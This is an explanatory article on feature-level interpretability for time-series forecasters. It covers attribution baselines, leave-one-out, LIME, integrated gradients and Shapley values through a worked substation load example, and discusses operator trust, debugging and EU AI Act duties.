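# Feature-level interpretability in time-series forecasting models, and its use for trust and debugging

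## What does feature-level interpretability mean for a forecasting model?

A forecasting model, or forecaster, takes a window of past measurements and predicts future ones. Grid companies use forecasters to plan the next day's electricity supply, and hospitals, telecom operators and factories use them for early warning of problems. Feature-level interpretability is the ability to state how much each input raised or lowered a given forecast, when that input was measured, and which future step it affected. The people who want this are mostly operators, who act on the forecasts, and developers, who build and repair the forecasters.

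Older forecasting models were easier to interpret. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's move from ARIMA, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, through gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to time-series foundation models. These are large forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without retraining. A person can read the few coefficients of an ARIMA model, but the larger of the two models that Meyer and colleagues released has 256 million parameters, and reading them would not explain why a particular forecast was high.

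### The forecasting set-up

The target is the quantity to predict, such as a region's electrical load. Every forecast has an information cutoff, the moment after which no measurements exist. The input window covers the *T* time steps up to that cutoff, and a value's lag is how far back in the window it lies. A window with *M* features contains *T* × *M* input cells, each holding the value of one feature at one lag. The output covers the next *H* steps, and a predicted value's horizon is how far ahead of the cutoff it lies.

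"Feature" here means an input variable, such as temperature or past load. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) instead uses the word for a latent direction inside a neural network, and breaks a forecaster's hidden states into patterns that can be inspected separately.

An input other than the target's own past is a covariate, and covariates differ in when their values arrive. A past-only covariate, such as the measured flow on a neighbouring power line, stops at the cutoff. A known-future covariate runs on past it: the calendar for next week already exists, and so does a shop's schedule of promotions. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, worked with both kinds and also with static covariates, which never change, such as the location of a store. Leaving the static ones aside, Meyer and colleagues' definition of the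 task comes to this:

ŷ(T+h) = f( y(1…T), x(1…T), z(1…T+H) ),  for h = 1, …, H

Here y is the target, x the past-only covariates, z the known-future covariates, and ŷ the forecast. Many current models forecast several quantiles for each step (the outcome should fall below the 90 per cent quantile nine times in ten). An attribution is a number that measures how much an input moved a single output, so with these models the analyst must first choose both a step and a quantile.

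In a realistically sized example, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*) forecast the load of TransnetBW, a German transmission operator, for the next 168 hours from the previous 168. Besides the past load, the inputs are the hour of the day, the day of the week, the month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. Each forecast uses 2,184 input values, from seven variables over the past week and six over the coming week.

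Of the covariates described as "known in advance", the calendar really is known, but tomorrow's temperature is itself a forecast. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) describes pipelines that first estimate the future covariates, then pass those estimates, errors included, to the target forecaster. In the load-forecasting tests of *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), the fine-tuned foundation model Chronos-2 led on every dataset when the future covariates were clean or only slightly noisy, but the older network TimesNet overtook it as the noise grew. Hertel and colleagues used a reconstruction of past weather, so their forecaster had better temperatures than a control room would have on the day. When an explanation attributes a higher load forecast to temperature, it means the predicted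 temperature, and it can be a correct account of the calculation even if the weather forecast was wrong.

Supplying a covariate, such as a temperature feed, does not guarantee that a forecaster uses it. Meyer and colleagues ran the same model with and without covariates and found that they raised its skill, a benchmark score for accuracy, by 6.3 points on tasks with known-future covariates but only 2.7 on tasks with past-only ones. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2 on a random walk, a series whose next move cannot be predicted from its past, with a copy of the series as the covariate. When the model received the copy as a known-future input, its forecasts were nearly perfect. When it received a past-only copy that ran ahead of the target, and so already contained the answer, the forecasts did not improve. Newer designs try to handle the two kinds of covariate better.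 For example, *Timestral* (2026), a family of foundation models, gives each series an explicit role.

### Which feature mattered?

A full feature-level explanation of a forecast identifies which variable mattered, at which lag, for which step of the forecast, and whether it pushed the forecast up or down. For the TransnetBW forecaster, explaining one forecast this way would take 2,184 attributions for each of 168 hours, or 366,912 numbers. That is too many to read, so every practical explanation merges or drops some of these details, and that choice determines what a reader can learn from it.

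Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) argue in *TempShap* that the most common shortcut, giving each feature a single number, hides both when in the window the feature acts and how its influence changes over the forecast. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) keep both kinds of information in *NVExplain*. They reason that the next hour's value depends on different lags than a value three days out, so their method produces a table of lags against horizons. Each column is a set of positive shares that add up to one, so the table shows which past lags influenced the forecast but not whether they raised or lowered it. It also does not separate the variables.

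Hertel and colleagues instead treat each past day of load as one block and each covariate as one block over the whole two weeks, which gives 13 blocks. They compute a signed attribution for each block at each of the 168 forecast hours. In their forecast starting on 1 December 2019, cold weather in the first days raises the predicted load and milder weather in the last two days lowers it. A single attribution for temperature over the whole forecast would have let these effects offset each other. Oddly, the month raises the predicted load in that forecast but lowers it strongly in the one starting on 17 December. The researchers think the first result comes from the preceding week, which fell in November. They can only call this likely, because their block for the month combines past and future values, so the explanation cannot show which of them caused the effect.

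### A linear example, worked through

The arithmetic of attribution is easiest to follow on a model small enough to write down. The substation here is invented, and so are its numbers. Its forecaster predicts tomorrow's load at 18:00, in megawatts (MW), as

forecast = 20 + 0.5*L* + *C*

where *L* is yesterday's load in MW and *C* is the number of degrees by which tomorrow's temperature will fall below 15 °C. On a usual day *L* is 60 and *C* is 5, which gives 20 + 30 + 5 = 55 MW. This time *L* is 80 and *C* is 12, and the forecast is 20 + 40 + 12 = 72 MW, or 17 above the usual.

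Yesterday's load, *L*, is 20 MW above its usual value, and each extra MW adds 0.5 MW to the forecast, so *L* contributes 10 MW. The cold, *C*, is 7 degrees above its usual value, and each extra degree adds 1 MW, so *C* contributes 7 MW. Together they account for all 17 MW. The constant 20 contributes nothing because it is the same on both days.

In a linear model, an input's contribution to a forecast is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its usual value. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves this for each lag of an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from a weighted sum of its own past values, and extends the result to models with outside inputs. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the same formula with the average as the usual value, and shows that the contributions then add up to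 the forecast minus the average forecast.

Attribution, which is how much an input contributed to a forecast, is easily confused with sensitivity, which is how strongly the forecast responds to that input. This forecaster's sensitivity to cold is always 1 MW per degree, but its attribution to cold is +7 MW today and zero on any day when *C* is 5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that inputs close to their reference value receive little attribution. A zero beside "cold" therefore doesn't mean that a sudden frost would leave the forecast unchanged, since three more degrees of cold would still add 3 MW.

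### Compared with what?

The "usual day" in the example is a baseline: the reference values that stand in for inputs treated as absent. Some baseline is unavoidable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split an output into a sum of contributions, puts it as a general rule that each of them needs a reference point, stated or not, and that most of them divide up the difference between the prediction and the prediction at that reference. Change the reference and the same forecast gets another explanation. Here is the 72 MW forecast against three baselines, the second being the invented values behind last week's forecast for the same hour:

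| Baseline | *L* | *C* | Forecast at baseline | Due to *L* | Due to *C* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 60 | 5 | 55 MW | +10 | +7 | +17 |
| Last week | 84 | 6 | 68 MW | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 20 MW | +40 | +12 | +52 |

Yesterday's high load is the main reason the forecast is high compared with the usual day, but a reason it is lower compared with last week. Both rows are correct, and a controller needs the first to explain why tomorrow is unusual and the second to adjust last week's schedule.

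The third row compares tomorrow's forecast with the forecast for a substation that had zero load yesterday. Few people would want this comparison, but a vector of zeros is a common default baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the problem. A patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, and the model correctly predicts high risk. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of exactly zero because the patient's value equals the baseline.

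Choosing a baseline is even harder for time series. Developers usually rescale continuous inputs so that zero stands for the mean, and Hertel and colleagues observe that a zero baseline then explains only the difference from the mean. That may be acceptable for load or temperature. With a non-holiday baseline, the holiday input necessarily gets zero attribution on every ordinary day. They find no sensible baseline for the day of the week, because the weekday sequences that occur are all equally common, and a constant sequence such as seven Mondays in a row never occurs.

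Instead of using a single reference, we can average over a set of past cases, but the explanation can then depend on which set we choose. In *Shapley Values*, a model estimates the sex of penguins and gives one male Adelie a low probability of being female. When the reference set includes penguins of every species, the penguin's bill length has the largest influence and pushes the estimate towards "female". When the set includes only Adelies, the low probability is mainly due to the penguin's body weight.

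### Why the sum came out exactly

Once the baseline was fixed, the split into +10 and +7 was unambiguous because the model is linear. *Shapley Values* states that the simple calculation "only works because of the linearity of the model".

Suppose the invented forecaster gains one more rule: add 6 MW whenever *L* is above 70 and *C* is above 10, because backup heaters also come on during cold days with heavy demand. The forecast for the usual day stays at 55 MW and the new forecast is 78 MW, so there are 23 MW to divide between the two inputs. If *L* changes first, the forecast rises by 10 MW, and changing *C* then adds 7 + 6 = 13 MW. If *C* changes first, it adds 7 MW, and *L* then adds 10 + 6 = 16 MW. The extra 6 MW are credited to whichever input changes second, but neither order is more correct, since the extra load needs both conditions. SHAP values, the best-known solution, average each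 input's contribution over all possible orders.

The order doesn't matter if no input's effect depends on the value of another, which is always true of a linear formula. Zhao and colleagues rely on this in their proof for forecasters of the form "constant plus weighted sum", a class that includes DLinear, a model used in practice. The extra rule also makes the choice of baseline matter. In the linear version, the forecast for an average day equals the average of all forecasts, so both give the same baseline. With the rule in place, the average day doesn't trigger the extra 6 MW but some days do, so the average forecast is above 55 MW and the two baselines differ.

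### Kinds of explanation

An attribution is a signed value for one feature in one forecast, whereas feature importance is an unsigned summary of how much a feature matters, usually over many forecasts. Importance is unsigned because positive and negative attributions cancel when averaged. In the linear example, the cold accounts for −5 MW on a mild day with *C* = 0 and +5 MW on a day with *C* = 10, so its average attribution is zero even though it moved both forecasts. Analysts therefore commonly average the absolute values. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call the result "makeshift" in *Summarize with Caution* because the underlying methods were not designed to describe a model as a whole.

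A feature ranking can lose information that matters in practice. In Hertel and colleagues' ranking for TransnetBW, temperature comes well below past load, the day of the week and the hour. Yet the same model raises its forecast sharply when the temperature drops below 15 °C by day or below freezing at night. A controller who relied on the ranking on a January evening could therefore underestimate the effect of temperature.

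This is an example of the difference between local explanations, which concern one forecast or a small group of them, and global explanations, which concern the whole model. Global explanations can still be signed. Hertel and colleagues also plot each input's value against its signed attribution over a full year, and that plot shows the effect of cold days, which the ranking does not.

The 2021 report on explainable AI from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes models that are interpretable by design, where "the model itself is the explanation", from post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a finished model. NIST's simplest example of the first kind is regression, and the linear substation formula fits it. The coefficients 0.5 and 1 explain the model globally, and putting in today's values explains today's forecast. For post-hoc explanations, Ozyegen, Ilic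 and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual method, which is to feed altered inputs to the trained model and record how its predictions change. This works on nearly any forecaster, but the explanation may not match the model, and the degree of match is called its faithfulness. NIST therefore treats the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the output, since a forecast can be right even when the explanation for it is wrong.

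Methods also differ in what they explain. Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's squared error, rather than the forecast itself, among the input cells. A positive number in their results therefore means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, whether it raised or lowered the predicted value. Because the calculation needs the actual outcome, it can help a developer investigate last month's misses but not an operator who has to decide before the outcome is known.

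The linear formula would answer most of these questions, but it can be less accurate. On the TransnetBW data, Hertel and colleagues measured a root mean squared error (the typical size of an error, with large errors weighted more heavily) of 554 MW for linear regression and 263 MW for a standard Transformer, a neural network with no coefficients that can be read this way.

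## What do operators and developers lose when the forecaster is a black box?

A Transformer has many parameters, but none of them alone gives the effect of a particular input. In the linear substation formula, the 1 in front of *C* is the effect of a degree of cold on any day of the year. A Transformer first turns the inputs for each time step into a list of numbers. The model that Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) trained on the TransnetBW load in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* uses lists of 128. The network then updates each list by adding a weighted mix of the others, with weights computed from the inputs themselves. Between mixes, each list passes through a nonlinear function. After a few rounds, every number depends on Monday's load, Tuesday's temperature and Thursday's holiday, and the effect of one more degree of cold varies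 with everything else in the window.

Much smaller networks have the same problem. In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) forecast mobile traffic from 20 past readings of one variable, taken three minutes apart. Their network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It has a memory of 200 numbers and uses roughly 160,000 parameters to process one hour of data. Each new reading changes how much of the old memory the network keeps, so the influence of a reading from 40 minutes ago depends on all the readings since.

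### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually judge a forecaster by its root mean squared error (RMSE) on data not used in training. That score does not show which inputs the model relies on.

The invented substation's formula was 20 + 0.5*L* + *C*. Suppose that throughout the test year, cold days followed one another so regularly that yesterday's load *L* was always 50 + 2*C*. The formula *L* − 5, which ignores the weather, then produces the same forecast every day that year, so the two formulas have the same RMSE.

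If a cold front arrives overnight, *C* jumps to 12 while yesterday's load is still the usual 60 MW. The formula with weather forecasts 62 MW, but the load-only formula still forecasts 55 MW. If the load meter fails on a usual day and sends a zero, the formulas forecast 25 MW and −5 MW respectively. Anyone who reads the formulas can see both weaknesses in advance. With two neural networks of equal RMSE, the developer may not discover them until such a day occurs.

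### When a forecast surprises the operator

The 72 MW forecast for the same substation is above the usual 55 MW. Before scheduling extra power, a controller would want to know whether the input readings are sound, whether the training data included similar days, and what is raising the forecast. The formula shows that most of the increase comes from yesterday's load, so the controller knows to check that meter reading first. With a black box, the controller sees only the 72 MW forecast and can accept or override it.

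Attribution directly shows only what is pushing the forecast up. It can point to a suspicious reading, but the controller needs a second meter to confirm that the reading is wrong. Someone also has to check the training data to find out whether it includes similar weather.

Hospital staff can read a forecast correctly and still lack the reasons behind it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed a prototype to 16 people at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or deputies who draw up shift plans and four nurses. A deep network forecast the demand for care and the number of unplanned absences over the next 30 days. Participants had little trouble identifying the days that needed action. Their average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed days and is 1 for a perfect answer, was at least 0.94. But nine wanted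 explanations in the forecast view, and one recalled being sceptical at first because nothing showed why absences should rise on 16 March.

In this study, showing how uncertain a forecast was did not prove a good substitute for showing its reasons. When the researchers added uncertainty bands, participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Asked for the days with the highest or lowest uncertainty, people often pointed to the peak or trough of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, and their F1 scores were between 0.28 and 0.50. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another would use it to plan spare staff for days when the absence forecast was uncertain. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the test questions, so the result is about how people read bands, not how well a model estimates them.

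One participant in the same study expressed complete trust in the system despite its opacity, which is risky if the forecast is wrong. People who want reasons may not decide differently once they have them. The prototype also suggested changes to the shift plan, and explaining those suggestions made almost no difference to how many people accepted them.

There is less evidence from grid control rooms, partly because few have such tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support there as "still in its infancy" and recommends introducing it in small steps, so that operators can learn and build trust. Its example, GridOptions, is one of the first such tools in a control room, but it supports decisions about the grid and is not a forecaster. In their foundation-model study, Hertel and colleagues argue that grid experts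 need to check whether a model responds properly to known physical relationships. For instance, cloud raises the load on the transmission grid because rooftop solar panels produce less. An operator who knows this can judge a forecast by its reasons if they are visible. This is plausible, but the study tested forecasters and did not show explanations to operators.

### The AT&T case

Fernández Pérez and colleagues write that telecom network managers also hesitate to trust opaque traffic forecasters, and that engineers find troubleshooting them daunting. They offer no survey to support these observations about the industry. In contrast, they say, decision trees for configuring new base stations won trust at the American operator AT&T because people could read them. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple tests, such as whether the site is urban, which an engineer can follow.

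AT&T's *Auric* (Mahimkar, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021) recommended settings for new radio channels and did not forecast anything. It reports that engineers found the decision trees' explanations "quite intuitive and easy to verify", but AT&T put a different method into service. That method uses a statistical test to find which attributes of a channel, such as its frequency or hardware, are associated with a setting. It then recommends the value shared by at least 75 per cent of existing channels with the same attributes. In four markets this voting method matched the network's current settings 95.48 per cent of the time, compared with 91.68 per cent for the decision tree and 91.7 per cent for a neural network with seven hidden layers. The readable tree was therefore almost as accurate as the deep network here. Limiting the vote to neighbouring channels, as the deployed version does, raised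 the match to 96.14 per cent.

The voting method is also easy to check, since an engineer can look up the matching channels. Mahimkar and colleagues call simple explanations extremely important for adoption. But they also report that engineers carefully validated the recommendations and their effect on service at first, then relaxed the checks as good results accumulated. In two months the network gained 1,251 new channels, and the system recommended changes to 143 of them. The case supports the idea that readable reasons help adoption, but it cannot separate their effect from the effect of good results.

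### Four faults behind one number

Developers have a different problem. When a forecaster performs badly, they need to find the cause, and very different causes can have the same effect on the RMSE:

| Fault | Example | RMSE in testing | RMSE in use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | A thermometer sticks at 15 °C | Normal | Rises | Fix the sensor |
| Leaked input | A load reading carries a timestamp one day too early | Too low | Rises | Remove the input and retrain |
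| Missing covariate | The model has no data on school holidays | High | High | Add the covariate |
| Shift in the data | Many households install heat pumps | Normal | Rises | Retrain on recent data |

A leaked input, which contains information from after the forecast's cutoff, lowers the RMSE in testing, so a developer who picks the model with the lowest error may pick the faulty one. Once the forecaster is in use, a leak, a bad sensor and a shift in the data all look like a rising error. Guessing the wrong cause can make the problem worse. Retraining is a sensible response to a shift, but after a sensor failure it fits the model to the faulty readings. Shifts are common enough that *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists them among the field's main open problems.

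Developers can split the error by date, hour or horizon, which often narrows the search for the cause. In the foundation-model study, Chronos-2 has an average error of 2.44 per cent over a test year, but Hertel and colleagues went through the year day by day and found that it struggled on some days close to public holidays, including 4 October, 23 December and 7 January. They suggest adding covariates for long weekends and school holidays. The dates show when the forecaster fails, but someone still has to test whether the missing covariates are the cause.

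Similar scores can also have unrelated causes. On the older TransnetBW data, the Temporal Fusion Transformer that Lim and colleagues designed has an RMSE of 391 MW, and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, has 387 MW. Hertel and colleagues trace part of the Transformer's error to the days before Christmas. Its attention mechanism cannot use later time steps, so its predictions for the first days of the horizon ignore holidays marked later in the same week, a cause that cannot be inferred from the RMSE alone.

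Sometimes a model's prediction is counted as an error because the data are wrong. AT&T's engineers examined 54,915 cases in which the recommended setting differed from the current one, all of which count as errors in the accuracy score. They judged 15,241 of the recommendations to be improvements and asked for them to be applied to the network. In 3,075 cases they kept the current value, either because the method lacked an important attribute such as terrain or because the channel was part of a trial of new settings. They needed further trials to decide on the rest, about two-thirds of the total.

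### Is a deep forecaster necessary?

All these losses would be avoidable if a readable model were just as accurate. Hertel and colleagues compared several forecasters on German load and on electricity prices, each time predicting a week from the week before:

| Forecaster | Load, RMSE in MW | Price, RMSE in €/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 652 | 49.5 |
| Linear regression | 554 | 40.3 |
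| XGBoost | 387 | 48.0 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 391 | 34.5 |
| Standard Transformer | 263 | 35.8 |

In forecasting load, the standard Transformer's error is 32 per cent below XGBoost's. It is also 291 MW below linear regression's, a gap of about 2 per cent of the region's typical peak load of 14 GW. In forecasting prices, XGBoost does worse than linear regression and hardly better than repeating last week's values, while the Transformer's advantage over linear regression shrinks to 11 per cent.

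The advantage of deep models on load also depends on having enough data. The foundation-model study covers only one-day-ahead forecasts, tested on 2024 and 2025. In it, a Transformer trained on 8.75 years of data has an RMSE of 207 MW, compared with 319 MW for the same design trained on one year. Chronos-2 reaches 229 MW without any training on this region. A grid company with a short record could therefore still benefit from a deep model if the model is pretrained. The study includes no linear or boosted model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a simpler forecaster would have lost.

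Other comparisons favour simpler models. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, tested gradient boosting with hand-made features, such as the hour, seasonal curves and moving averages, against a small version of Chronos. They used MASE, which divides a model's average error by that of a naive seasonal forecast, so a score below 1 beats the naive forecast. On electricity use, the boosted model scored 0.84 and Chronos 2.33. The boosted model also won on pedestrian counts, but on share prices the winner depended on the error measure.

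This is weaker evidence against deep forecasting than it appears. The electricity data are one series, about two weeks long. Chronos had only the series' past values, without covariates, and it predicted six hours at once, while the boosted model predicted one step at a time. Still, a survey by Kim and colleagues supports the general point, reporting that simple linear models can outperform Transformers and that no single design dominates the field.

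Boosted trees are also opaque. The boosted model of Widener and colleagues has 500 trees for each series, too many for anyone to trace and add up in their head. It is easier to explain than a deep network because software can use the trees' structure to compute SHAP values efficiently, but the explanation is still post-hoc. The models people can read are linear regression and single small trees, but on German load linear regression has twice the Transformer's error.

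It therefore makes sense to train a readable model first and compare its accuracy with a deep model's on one's own data. If the gap is as small as AT&T's between its tree and neural network, there is little reason to accept a black box. If it is as large as TransnetBW's, the operator has a good reason to use the deep model but needs another way to see what drives its forecasts.

### What EU law requires

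Papers on explainable forecasting, including both load-forecasting studies above, often cite the European Union's AI Act. But the Act's main duties on transparency and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, and many forecasters may not be in that category.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and digital networks. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines (2026) treat infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it is intended for use as a "safety component" and meets further conditions. On that reading, a forecaster for planning tomorrow's electricity supply could well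 fall outside the category. However, the draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

For systems that do qualify, Article 13 requires a design transparent enough for the organisations using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

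These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The new date for the product route, which would cover a hospital forecaster that counts as a medical device, is 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

The Act does not prescribe feature attribution. Hertel and colleagues, who develop attribution methods, concede that explainability techniques are "not always required" for compliance, though they can support human oversight. For example, a provider might choose SHAP values to help a controller interpret a forecast.

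## How is one forecast divided among its inputs?

Post-hoc attribution methods run the forecaster on altered inputs or use the network's gradients, which measure how the forecast changes with a tiny change in each input. Methods differ in which alterations they try and how they combine the results, so they can divide the same forecast differently among its inputs.

The invented substation is small enough to show why. Its formula is again 20 + 0.5*L* + *C*, plus 6 MW for backup heaters when load and cold are both high. *L* has risen from its usual 60 to 80 and *C* from 5 to 12, which leaves a rise of 23 MW to divide. Setting each input to its usual value or to today's gives four forecasts:

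| Yesterday's load *L* | Cold *C* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 55 MW |
| Today's | Usual | 65 MW |
| Usual | Today's | 62 MW |
| Today's | Today's | 78 MW |

### Leave-one-out and occlusion

Leave-one-out starts from today's forecast and returns one input at a time to its baseline value. With the usual load, the forecast falls from 78 to 62 MW, so *L* is credited with 16 MW. With the usual cold, it falls to 65 MW, so *C* is credited with 13 MW. These add up to 29 MW, 6 MW more than the actual rise, because returning either input to its baseline switches off the heaters and their 6 MW is counted twice. Starting from the usual day and changing one input at a time credits *L* with 10 MW and *C* with 7 MW, which leaves out the heaters' 6 MW.

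The leave-one-out differences, 16 and 13, are not shares of a total, but leave-one-out is still the right method for some questions. For example, a controller who suspects a faulty load meter can use it to find what the forecast would be with a normal reading, which is 62 MW.

Occlusion applies the same idea to part of a window, such as one feature at one lag. Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, define an input cell's score as the absolute change in the forecast when they mask that cell, with a separate score for each forecast step. The score therefore doesn't show whether the cell raised or lowered the forecast. Their own method also masks all features at a lag together, then multiplies the score of each cell at that lag by the size of the resulting change in the forecast. The products can rank cells, but they are no longer in megawatts.

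A masked cell needs a replacement value. Islam and Fox use random numbers from a normal distribution, which matches the scale of their rescaled inputs. In *Time Interpret*, a software library, Enguehard (2023) describes drawing the value from resampled real data instead, so that the altered window looks more like a real one.

### LIME: a simple formula fitted nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed replacing the complex model with a simple one that is accurate only near the case in question. Their method, LIME, creates many altered versions of the input by switching parts of it off, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. It minimises

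Σ π(*z*) · ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) )² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the model, *g* the simple formula, *z* an altered version and π(*z*) its weight. Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short, for instance by allowing only a few inputs. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The substation example has only four versions of the inputs to try. Suppose the weight halves for each input returned to its usual value, so that today's version has weight 1, the two mixed versions ½ each and the usual day ¼. The best-fitting formula then starts at 52⅓ MW and adds 14 MW for *L* and 11 MW for *C*. These add up to 25 MW, but the model's forecast rises by only 23 MW from the usual day to today. The formula's forecast for today is 77⅓ MW, compared with the model's 78 MW.

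The coefficients depend on the weights. With equal weights, *L* receives 13 and *C* receives 10. As the weights concentrate on today's case, the coefficients approach 16 and 13, the leave-one-out values. So the analyst's definition of "close" partly determines the explanation, and the forecaster does not determine which definition is right. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear formula may fail to describe a model that is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing the result to the user.

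### Integrated gradients: a path from the baseline

A gradient alone is a poor attribution because it can be zero for a feature that affected the forecast. Suppose a cable limits the substation's load to 75 MW, and the forecaster has learned this. On a very cold day the forecast is 75 MW, and one more degree of cold would not change it. The gradient for cold is therefore zero, even though the cold helped raise the forecast from 55 MW. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat this as a basic failure. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. They also require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal calculations differ.

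Their method, integrated gradients, moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

attribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*( *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) ) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Each input's attribution is its change from the baseline, times its average gradient along the line. If the forecaster is continuous, the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

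The substation's heater rule adds its 6 MW all at once. The gradient does not capture this jump, so integrated gradients would assign 10 MW to *L* and 7 MW to *C* and leave the 6 MW unassigned. The method is also unsuitable for boosted trees, because their forecasts change only in jumps. A neural network would normally learn a gradual version of the rule. Suppose the heaters' extra load grows in proportion to the product of the rises in *L* and *C*, reaching 6 MW at today's values. Along the line, the effect of one more MW of yesterday's load then climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 MW. The average is 0.65, and multiplying it by the 20 MW rise in *L* gives 13 MW. The same calculation for *C* gives 10 MW.

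If the extra load instead grows with the square of the cold, all four forecasts in the table stay the same, but integrated gradients gives 12 to *L* and 11 to *C*. A method that only switches inputs between two values cannot detect this difference, because it never runs the forecaster on the values in between.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural path because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and they give new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

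Forecasting software can already divide a forecast among its inputs. Nixtla's NeuralForecast library returns a signed value for each lag and covariate at each forecast step, using integrated gradients by default. Its tutorial explains forecasts of airline passenger numbers. For the first forecast step of one series, the baseline forecast is 396.092 and the model's forecast is 412.804, and a chart shows how much each input contributes to the difference of about 16.7. In the tutorial, the baseline plus all attributions matches the forecast to within 0.1 per cent. The default baseline is an input of zeros, which can cause problems. For models that forecast a range, the library explains only the median unless the user also asks for the lower and upper bounds.

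### Shapley values: an average over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a forecast, the inputs are the players, and a coalition is any subset of them. The payoff *v*(*S*) is the forecast when the inputs in coalition *S* have today's values and the others have their baseline values. With *F* for the full set of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

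φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The bracket is the change in the forecast when *i* joins *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

With two inputs there are two orders, so each bracket has weight ½. *L* adds 10 MW when it comes first and 16 MW when it comes second, so it receives the average, 13 MW. *C* adds 7 MW when it comes first and 13 MW when it comes second, so it receives 10 MW. Each input gets half of the heaters' 6 MW.

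Four axioms, or conditions of fairness, lead to this formula and no other:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference, here 13 + 10 = 23.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the forecast receives zero.
- Additivity: if a forecast is the sum of two models' outputs, the values for the two models add up too.

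Additivity gives a quick check on the attributions in the substation example. The linear formula contributes 10 and 7, and the heater rule adds 3 to each, for totals of 13 and 10. Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom except efficiency, which is why each of its numbers looks reasonable on its own.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions. LIME and several other methods explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per input. Lundberg and Lee proved that, of methods in this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions close to the axioms. They then found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, requires the simple formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the actual input. For the substation, the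 formula must give 55 MW at the baseline and 78 MW at the actual input. Of all the ways to split the 23 MW difference between the two coefficients, 13 and 10 fit the two mixed cases best.

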